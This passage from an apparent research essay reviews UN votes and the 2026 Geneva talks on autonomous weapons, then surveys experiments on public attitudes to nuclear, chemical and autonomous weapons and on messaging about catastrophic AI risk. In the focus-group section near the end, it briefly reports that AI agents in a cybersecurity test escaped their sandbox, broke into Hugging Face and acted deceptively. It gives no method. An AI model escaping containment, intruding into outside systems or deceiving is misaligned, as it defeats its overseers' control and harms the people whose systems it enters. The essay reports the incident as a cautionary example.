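| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In 2026, 163 states voted in favour in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been very high from the start and has barely changed. These votes commit governments to little. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and the 2025 one only urged the CCW to finish its discussions. Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 text "extremely disappointing" because it did not start negotiations.

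Security concerns are easier to see in the list of dissenters than in the vote totals. Russia and Belarus voted against the resolution in both 2023 and 2024, and China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye abstained both times. India voted against it in 2023 and abstained in 2024. The abstainers in 2024 also included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Within months, the first four had decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Governments that feared a Russian attack were evidently reluctant to restrict weapons that might help them resist it, even in a resolution with no legal force.

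Supporters use different arguments. Egypt's delegate told the committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Pakistan, by contrast, has often warned about regional stability. It has nuclear weapons and a richer rival, India, that can invest more in military AI, so it has a strategic interest in limits as well as a principled one.

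The major powers that resist a treaty seldom defend machines that kill without supervision. Russia says the existing laws of war are sufficient. The United States prefers voluntary standards, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that dozens of countries have endorsed. China has said it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few armies would want one. Among other conditions, the weapon must be lethal, impossible to switch off and able to go on learning. As with poison gas by 1997, the argument has moved from whether the weapon is acceptable to whether a treaty is needed. The stigma is easier for governments to accept this time, because they can condemn an extreme machine and go on developing ordinary ones.

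### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Guterres and the Red Cross called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. The CCW's member states responded that year by asking a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The experts had to agree by consensus and had until the review conference in November 2026 to finish.

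Support for negotiations grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states said the experts' draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol.

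During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up about three quarters of its 128 members. The campaign's larger figure of 130 covers countries worldwide, and the campaign counts only about a dozen opponents.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. According to Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in brackets by Thursday evening, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". They had also qualified the purpose of the new protocol, which would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

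Delegates kept negotiating behind closed doors through Friday night. Hoping to bring in Russia and the United States, supporters of a treaty settled for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts instead of a "protocol". Around two in the morning they offered a text that left the instrument's legal force undecided but kept the word "negotiate" and the references to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of these words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the references to prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

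Under the final text, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so any one of them can still block a treaty. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

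The evidence against Russia is more specific than the evidence against the United States. Løvold names the words that Russia refused, and says its head of delegation reportedly claimed he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind. He says more generally that the United States helped to weaken the text during the week. However, the United States openly preferred non-binding norms, and it did not need to refuse the final wording if Russia was going to. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Lex International said in September that India and Israel were also among the main opponents.

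The campaign's original argument, that machines would break the laws of war, may have made the opponents' task easier. A government could reply that those laws already forbid such violations, as Russia did in Geneva. Supporters then had to make the more technical argument that the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting. An argument from dignity or stability is not open to the same reply, because no existing treaty forbids a state from joining an arms race in autonomous weapons.

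A better argument probably would not have changed Russia's vote, though, in the middle of a war in which drones matter so much. Rival powers would also struggle to verify a mutual limit. Satellites can count missile silos, but a software update may be all it takes to make a remotely controlled drone autonomous. A government that feared cheating would have little reason to accept a limit, even if it fully agreed with Altmann and Sauer about escalation.

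### What Biden and Xi agreed

The United States and China were among the powers that would not accept a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they did agree on narrower commitments. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The reasoning concerned stability, since a computer error that launched a nuclear weapon could destroy both countries whatever their leaders wanted.

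The statement is not legally binding. Each government published it in its own account of the meeting, with no treaty, inspections or penalty for breaking the promise. It covers two of the nine nuclear-armed states and does not commit later presidents. It also leaves out most of what worries specialists. AI could still interpret the radar data, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a response, even if formal control stayed with a frightened leader who had ten minutes to decide.

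Neither government had to change its plans. American policy already required human involvement in nuclear decisions, and the United States, Britain and France had publicly committed to this in 2022. In May 2024, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Still, Chinese and American leaders had now stated this principle together, which gives later negotiators wording to start from.

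The different outcomes in Lima and Geneva do not show that stability framing works better than humanitarian framing. Biden and Xi renounced something that neither was known to want, while campaigners in Geneva were asking armies to restrict weapons they were already buying. A UN resolution on the same danger as the Lima statement offers a fairer comparison, because it came from states outside that agreement. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a text on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution on autonomous weapons had much wider support in the same committee that autumn.

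According to the United Nations, France and Russia were among the nine states that voted against the nuclear text when the full Assembly adopted it. France had already promised to keep humans in control, so it more likely objected to other countries writing rules for its nuclear forces than to human control itself.

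## Survey experiments on nuclear, chemical and autonomous weapons

It is hard to tell from a diplomat's vote which argument, if any, persuaded the government. Researchers can test arguments more directly on the public through survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different messages and then ask everyone the same question. Because of the random assignment, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the message.

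Ordinary polls are more common. They measure how many people favour a treaty or a weapon, but not what would change those people's minds.

### Arguments against the nuclear ban

Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested objections to the TPNW on 1,219 Americans. A control group read no argument, while four other groups each read a different reason to oppose the treaty. Three of the reasons came from US government statements, and the fourth was a claim about what similar people thought.

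About 65 per cent of the control group wanted the United States to join, and support was lower in all the other groups. In *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis, found no serious errors and calculated separate results for women and men. The table shows the change in support in percentage points.

| Argument against the treaty | Everyone | Women | Men |
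|---|---|---|---|
| It has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| The country needs nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| People like you oppose it | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |
| It would undermine the NPT | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |

Either of the first two arguments alone reduced a clear majority to slightly less than half. The margin of error on each overall estimate is about nine points, which is too large to tell which of the two was stronger, and the effect of the NPT argument is barely distinguishable from zero. Democrats responded most to the criticism of enforcement and Republicans to the security argument.

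Women started out more favourable to the treaty than men (72 per cent to 58 per cent), and the security argument changed women's support much more than men's. Daarstad and colleagues also report that the NPT argument made men more supportive, but the 2.9-point rise could easily be due to chance.

None of the arguments had much effect on people's general opposition to nuclear weapons, so Americans could evidently turn against a ban treaty while still opposing the weapons. The experiment is good evidence that a security argument can weaken support for a humanitarian treaty. It probably overstates what a government could achieve in a real debate, though, because no participants read a campaigner's reply.

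The same three researchers had already run a parallel experiment in Japan, with very different results. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports their survey of 1,333 people in August 2019. In the control group, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join the treaty, 17.7 per cent were opposed and 7.3 per cent were undecided. Three other groups read either that the treaty might undermine American nuclear protection, that it had no effective way to verify disarmament, or that it could damage the NPT. A fourth group read that 74 per cent of people who answered like them opposed the treaty, an invented figure that the researchers later corrected.

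Support was between 72 and 75 per cent in every group. With about 260 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, but probably not one as large as the effect of the security argument in the United States.

Most likely, Japanese respondents had already made up their minds. The share of undecided answers was low for a Japanese survey, while many Americans may have been reading about the treaty for the first time. The survey also began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when the subject was in the news. Decades of testimony from survivors may have made the Japanese public resistant to security arguments, as supporters of humanitarian framing would hope, but the comparison cannot prove this because the two countries differ in many other ways.

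### What people mean when they support a ban

In 2018 ICAN publicised a poll in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, all of which host American nuclear weapons. More than two thirds of respondents in each country wanted their government to join the TPNW (Common Dreams, 2018).

A later Dutch survey suggests that much of this support depends on what other countries do. In September 2020 the polling company Kieskompas asked 1,603 Dutch adults about several conditions for joining, and they could agree with more than one. Only 13 per cent thought the Netherlands should never join. The most popular option, joining once all the nuclear-armed states did, had 59 per cent support. Joining together with other European members of NATO had 49 per cent, and joining regardless of what other countries did had 48 per cent.

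Campaigners were asking the Netherlands to act alone, since no nuclear power intended to join. Among people aged 30 or younger, 59 per cent supported this, but no older age group had a majority in favour. A plain yes-or-no question therefore overstates the Dutch public's willingness to act alone.

*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Herzog, Rodriguez and Sukin, 2026) reports the largest survey on the subject, conducted in June 2023 with 27,250 people in 24 countries. Support for the treaty banning nuclear weapons ranged from 68 to 85 per cent across countries, according to *Global Public Views on Nuclear Deterrence and Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), a summary of the findings by VCDNP, a Vienna research centre. Average support was almost the same in countries under American nuclear protection (75 per cent) as in non-nuclear countries without it (77 per cent).

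Many of the same people also wanted the bomb. Clear majorities in eight places would approve if their own government built nuclear weapons or added to its arsenal:

| Place | Would approve (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Egypt | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 79 |
| India | 75 |
| South Korea | 69 |
| Turkey | 66 |
| Indonesia | 62 |
| Taiwan | 60 |
| Nigeria | 56 |

Indonesia and Nigeria are members of the ban treaty. Opinion about using nuclear weapons was just as mixed. Across the whole sample, 65 per cent disagreed that using nuclear weapons could be moral, most of them strongly. Yet 53 per cent would approve of the United States using them in response to a conventional attack on an ally, and in every country a majority would approve if the attack were nuclear.

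Herzog, Rodriguez and Sukin combined such questions into one score for deterrence and another for disarmament. In every country, most people scored at least one point on each. This is weak evidence that their views are contradictory, because someone can want a world without nuclear weapons and still want an ally to retaliate while those weapons exist. The researchers think the two positions are often compatible, but their survey cannot show how people reconcile them.

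The question's wording probably affected the answers, because it described the treaty as one that "seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide". A South Korean could say yes while imagining that North Korea would disarm too. Only 31 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to cut its arsenal unilaterally. Support for a ban is therefore weak evidence that people reject deterrence, but supporters of deterrence can't count these people as opponents of disarmament.

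Treaties that limit nuclear weapons without abolishing them are also popular. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) describes a survey of 5,002 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, carried out in September and October 2023. Respondents in all five countries said they knew rather little about nuclear arms control, but 94 per cent of the Americans called New START important to their country's security after reading what it did.

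Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2025), in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age*, argue that people judge arms control treaties by rules of thumb because the details are so technical, and that politicians and experts can change opinion by appealing to those rules. The researchers tested this with a survey in the same five countries and an experiment in the United States and Britain on messages from politicians and experts. Their argument partly addresses Schelling's worry that strategic stability was too hard to explain, since voters may support a stabilising treaty without following the reasoning behind it. But such support is easy to lose, and people who have only just learned that a treaty exists may not notice when it lapses, as New START did.

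### Approving a nuclear or chemical strike

If a weapon carries a strong stigma, people should refuse to use it even when it would work well. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this on Americans and found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. Respondents cared mostly about military usefulness. A reader commenting on Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) quotes one version of the scenario, in which a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy a laboratory in Syria but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. In that version, 39 per cent preferred the nuclear strike and 52 per cent were willing to approve it.

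In Sagan and Valentino's 2017 study, nearly 60 per cent of American respondents would have backed a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

Other studies suggest that support for using nuclear weapons can change with what a survey draws attention to. In 2020 the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery argued that Americans' views on nuclear weapons depend on a wider norm against killing civilians. According to *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), their work also suggests that reminding people of the law can change their support for a strike. Koch and Wells found that a vivid description of the effects of a nuclear explosion significantly reduced support for using nuclear weapons.

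That last result is the closest thing to an experimental test of the humanitarian campaigners' method, and it supports that method. It also fits the findings of Press, Sagan and Valentino. People think about what they have just read, whether that is soldiers' lives saved or burns. Entman's AIDS example worked in much the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether people find chemical or nuclear weapons worse. For *The lesser evil?*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) recruited 2,350 Americans and Britons and described a war in which their countries had invaded North Korea after destroying its nuclear and chemical weapons. The commander then proposed one of three kinds of attack. Approval was 43 per cent for conventional bombing, 21 per cent for nuclear strikes and 14 per cent for chemical strikes.

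The respondents knew that nuclear weapons would kill more civilians. The expected death toll, which ranged from 25,000 to 160,000 across versions of the survey, did not significantly affect their responses. In a second survey, most people thought nuclear and chemical weapons equally immoral. But more than twice as many linked "rogue states" with chemical weapons as with nuclear weapons, and 60 per cent linked nuclear weapons with modern, powerful countries, while only 6 per cent linked chemical weapons with them. These results support Price's view that the gas taboo marks which countries count as civilised. They also suggest that ICAN still has far to go, since its supporters hoped the ban would strip nuclear weapons of this kind of prestige.

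Allison and colleagues found the opposite order. In January 2023, they asked 1,046 Americans to compare possible American strikes on a weapons factory in China or Russia during a war over the East China Sea. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths. Each person judged ten pairs of strikes, rating approval from 1 to 5. A conjoint experiment like this estimates how much each feature matters when the others stay the same.

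| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| 95 per cent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |

Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support. More of their respondents also said the number of deaths had been very important to them (71 per cent) than said so of the type of weapon (58 per cent). But by the estimates above, switching to nuclear weapons lowered approval more than the largest increase in deaths did. When people had to choose between a nuclear strike with good odds of success and a non-nuclear one with worse odds, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear strike.

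The choice of enemy may explain much of the difference between these studies. North Korea could no longer hit back in the first scenario, while China and Russia could reply with nuclear weapons in the second. Allison and colleagues doubt that fear of retaliation matters much, because about 87 per cent of respondents expected a serious counterattack whether the strike was conventional or chemical. But they didn't ask how bad the counterattack would be, and a person who expects a nuclear reply to a nuclear strike has a selfish reason to oppose the strike as well as a moral one.

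More than two thirds of the same Americans strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but fewer than a third strongly supported a ban on cluster munitions. The 2008 convention has evidently not given cluster munitions a comparable stigma in the United States.

People may also hide their views in surveys. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) tested for this with list experiments in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, so the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share of people who agree with it. Between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans misreported their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly.

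Polls therefore overstate sincere opposition to gas. But the theory of stigma predicts that supporters will hide their views for fear of disapproval.

### Autonomous weapons and the "public conscience"

Polls on autonomous weapons have had a legal purpose as well as a political one. The Hague Convention of 1899 refers to the "dictates of the public conscience", and Human Rights Watch cited that passage in *Losing Humanity* as a reason to prohibit the weapons. Opponents of a ban therefore had an interest in showing that the public was less sure about prohibiting them.

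*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reported the first results. Most Americans in the survey opposed the weapons. Opposition was stronger among people with military experience or family in the forces than among the general public, and it was highest among active-duty troops. Asked to explain their answers in their own words, opponents tended to cite moral principles, while supporters mostly wanted to protect their own country's forces. Ipsos later ran polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in more than two dozen countries, in which about three in five people opposed the weapons.

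In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) then tested how firm this opposition was. When asked a neutral question, 48 per cent of his American respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support was significantly higher in groups who read that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives.

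Horowitz told an audience at Colgate University that moral objections to autonomous weapons also faded when people heard that adversaries were already developing and using them, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* in The Colgate Maroon-News. He concluded that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience.

Carpenter replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that he had tested only messages in the weapons' favour. His participants were not told that the machines might malfunction, kill civilians or make war more likely, although people in her own survey had raised all of these worries. She also saw conscience as a check on practical temptations, so she thought it proved little that some people gave way when a researcher told them the weapons were necessary and effective.

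Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that people already opposed the weapons, so the informative test was whether anything would weaken their opposition. He also argued that few people know much about the subject, and that politicians and campaigners would supply their own reasons in any real debate. Both his reply and Carpenter's criticism are sound, but Carpenter's limits what can be concluded from the experiment. The experiment shows that opposition is conditional, but not which side would win if people heard both. The respondents were also a convenience sample, not selected to represent the country.

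His finding about rivals is a problem for campaigners who warn of an arms race. They have to say that other countries are building autonomous weapons, and hearing this made people more willing to build them. The warning may work only if people also believe that a limit would bind rivals.

The newest survey covers a wider range of military uses. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". People in all nine countries found the defence system the least acceptable. They were more comfortable with AI that picked possible targets for air strikes.

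People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were more likely to reject the fully autonomous system, but no more likely to reject military AI in general. The best predictor of overall support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a willingness to use military force. The phrase "killer robots" therefore seems to describe what people dislike most.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who worried about AI, including its threat to jobs and to humanity's survival, were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary. Perhaps people who think AI is powerful expect it to be both riskier and more useful in war. The survey was not an experiment, so it cannot show whether warning people about AI would make them favour its military use.

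### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments tests both framings on the same audience. A direct test would give one group a humanitarian case for a treaty, another a strategic-stability case for the same treaty, and a third no argument. In the American and Japanese experiments on the TPNW, every message opposed the treaty, and the security argument was a defence of deterrence, with no reference to crises or first strikes. Horowitz proposed in 2016 that researchers compare moral, humanitarian and military messages for and against autonomous weapons, which would come close to a direct test.

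Experiments on military strikes allow a partial comparison of humanitarian and strategic-stability framing because they vary both civilian deaths and military advantage. But participants are asked whether to use a weapon in a war that has already begun. Somebody who would never approve a nuclear strike may still want to keep the missiles as a deterrent, and a strike's effectiveness differs from its effect on an enemy's fear of attack.

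The best hint about how audiences differ comes from a survey that asked Americans why they opposed nuclear use. People with military training were more likely than the general public to mention retaliation against Americans and damage to the norm of non-use, according to UMass Amherst. The general public worried more about mass starvation, fire and radiation. Equal numbers in both groups feared unnecessary suffering among troops or a breach of treaties. These differences fit the common assumption that officers respond to strategic arguments and other people to humanitarian ones. But the survey asked people why they already opposed nuclear use, and different arguments might be needed to change someone's view.

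### From answers to policy

A survey can measure how many people support a treaty without showing whether they care enough to act on it. In Japan, 72 per cent of the governing party's supporters wanted to join the TPNW in 2019, yet they supported the party even though its government had rejected the treaty. Baron and colleagues predicted that Japanese leaders would be unable to avoid the treaty and might at least send observers to a meeting of its members, but Japan was still refusing to do so seven years after the survey.

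These experiments also do not show how long a message's effect lasts. The researchers questioned people once, soon after they had read the message, whereas real campaigns repeat their messages for years while opponents answer them. Opinion can change over decades. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, and by 2020 two thirds thought that no country should have nuclear weapons, according to the Chicago Council's *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* (2020). However, the two questions were different, and much else happened in between.

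Officials are harder to recruit for surveys than the public, and their views can differ. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found substantial gaps between elites and the public in support for nuclear and chemical strikes, according to Peace Research Center Prague. A message that persuades voters may therefore not persuade defence officials.

Public opinion can still influence officials. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin, Herzog and colleagues (2025) presented British parliamentarians and American and British government employees with several nuclear crises, varying the level of public support for a strike. High support made them noticeably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against an enemy that had none. It had less effect when the enemy had already attacked with nuclear weapons. The officials were deciding whether to use a weapon their country already had, so the experiment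 did not test whether public pressure would persuade them to give it up.

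## Message tests on catastrophic AI risk

Researchers who test messages about AI risk measure whether people believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, whether they support a policy that might prevent one, or whether they would act on their concern, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. A message can raise one of these without affecting the others. Similarly, people can support a nuclear treaty without caring enough about it to change their vote.

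Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a 2026 survey of 3,008 registered American voters. In the survey, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. The title is a little unfair, since a voter who can name only two issues may worry about AI and still put prices and health care first.

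Support for regulating AI is much broader than belief in AI-caused extinction. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 78 per cent preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI and 8 per cent preferred no regulation. The institute advocates AI safety policy, but support for oversight was at least 59 per cent under all eight wordings it tried. Most American voters therefore already favour some regulation, and campaigners have more to gain from making it a priority for voters than from persuading more of them to support it.

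### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would move Americans to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people four messages at a time, drawn at random from a set of 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, so they can't rate them all highly.

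The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which also performed the most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People were more likely to reject than to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk did worst. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

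Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they get one. They also underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve as fast as the warnings suggest. And they engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives. Parents can imagine a chatbot harming a child more easily than they can imagine an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. Google searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

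Avoidance of death is the least convincing of these explanations. The Raine story is about a death, yet it held people's attention, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality. Personal relevance fits the results better, although Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of the three mechanisms in the case of AI.

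Personal relevance may not be enough to change views on policy. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories, with an AI system's help, about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. One experiment concerned cuts to science funding and the other a cyberattack on satellites. Writing the stories made both problems feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). Support for the relevant policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less divisive.

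The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an obvious counter-example, since it drew a huge audience to a story about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not remote from experience at the time, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

That is a reasonable answer for Europe and Japan, but less so for Americans, few of whom had lived in a bombed city. The film also showed ordinary people in familiar towns, which a one-sentence message about extinction cannot do. The test may therefore have shown that extinction is hard to convey in a sentence, and a longer story might do better.

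The researchers are also advocates. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, one at Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, and they write openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they have a professional interest in concluding that better public campaigns are necessary.

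A more important limit is that the method ranks messages against one another, so the message in last place might still persuade people who read it alone. Choosing a sentence as compelling is also very different from contacting a politician. In the researchers' focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw the problem as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme may therefore do little to produce the action the researchers wanted.

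### Can an argument change the estimate?

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts tested arguments on about 570 Americans in four small polls, which it described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments and then estimated again. In the main poll, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

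Even that small effect depended on people hearing only one side, and in most campaigns the other side also speaks. In the first round, when each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity but only described how AI might help produce music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. The poll was small and informal, but this result is a reason for caution about any test in which people say which message they find compelling, including the test of jobs and extinction.

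The argument from expert opinion did worst. It told people that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 per cent, but the median participant had already put it at 11 per cent. One reader suggested that the experts' figure may have pulled people's estimates down. The most effective arguments described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing dangerous tools, rather than AI as a hostile new species.

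A longer discussion seems to change views more. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

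People who knew least about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate (per cent) | No change (per cent) | Lowered estimate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 | 52 | 10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 75 | 3 |
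| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

People who already knew the subject were harder to persuade, as in the Japanese experiment on the nuclear ban. Warnings about AI may therefore become less persuasive as more people hear them.

The Harvard audience was far from typical: they had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The researchers also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised the estimates. But the assumption was the same before and after, so it does not explain the increase.

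The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, wrote the statement that calls AI risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cites an earlier survey in which 59 per cent of people agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. When the researchers asked people who disagreed why, the most common reason, mentioned by 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more. These people might accept that the risk is real but not put it first.

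Reading can also change some opinions within an hour. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave a separate group extracts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people in this "Doomsday" group came away with a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and with less confidence in safety testing.

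However, participants' views on whether humans might lose control of AI did not clearly change, although this belief concerns catastrophe most directly. The group may have been too small to reveal a change. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions before and after the reading about both safety testing and loss of control, which may explain part of any difference in the answers. The result on AI's overall effect is firmer because they asked the same question both times.

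### A warning and an example

The research firm Engagious tested a complete argument for AI regulation in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each point. In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

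Between the two rounds, details of a real incident became public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and acted deceptively.

Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with a simple account of these events. Most participants had not heard of the events, and many were horrified. Conservatives as well as liberals now found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe.

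The AI Impacts poll had also found expert opinion unpersuasive, which supports this result. A warning from a company leader can also prompt people to ask why he is still building the technology. The Hugging Face incident does not depend on anyone's reputation in the same way. Like the near-accidents with nuclear weapons that campaigners described in Nayarit and Vienna, it makes a much larger disaster easier to imagine.

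The two rounds were not a controlled experiment, because the second script also made two other changes, either of which could have helped. It admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. Focus groups are also small, and participants influence one another, so they are better for finding out why people react to a message than for estimating how many would. Engagious did not measure whether the horror lasted. That is doubtful if people soon recover from such shocks, as Boyer suspected students did after watching a film about Hiroshima.

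The story also changed participants' beliefs about a future catastrophe, but their support for policy did not seem to depend on those beliefs. In the first round, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, participants had supported six measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives accepted these specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted the bureaucracy. A frightening example might still make people treat the rules as urgent, but Engagious did not test that.

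### The race with China

Strategic-stability framing of AI usually describes a race in which the United States and China each develop AI too quickly for fear that the other will get ahead, which could lead to a war or a system that nobody controls. But the same rivalry can also be an argument against restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies present leadership in AI as a matter of national survival, which makes almost any regulation look dangerous.

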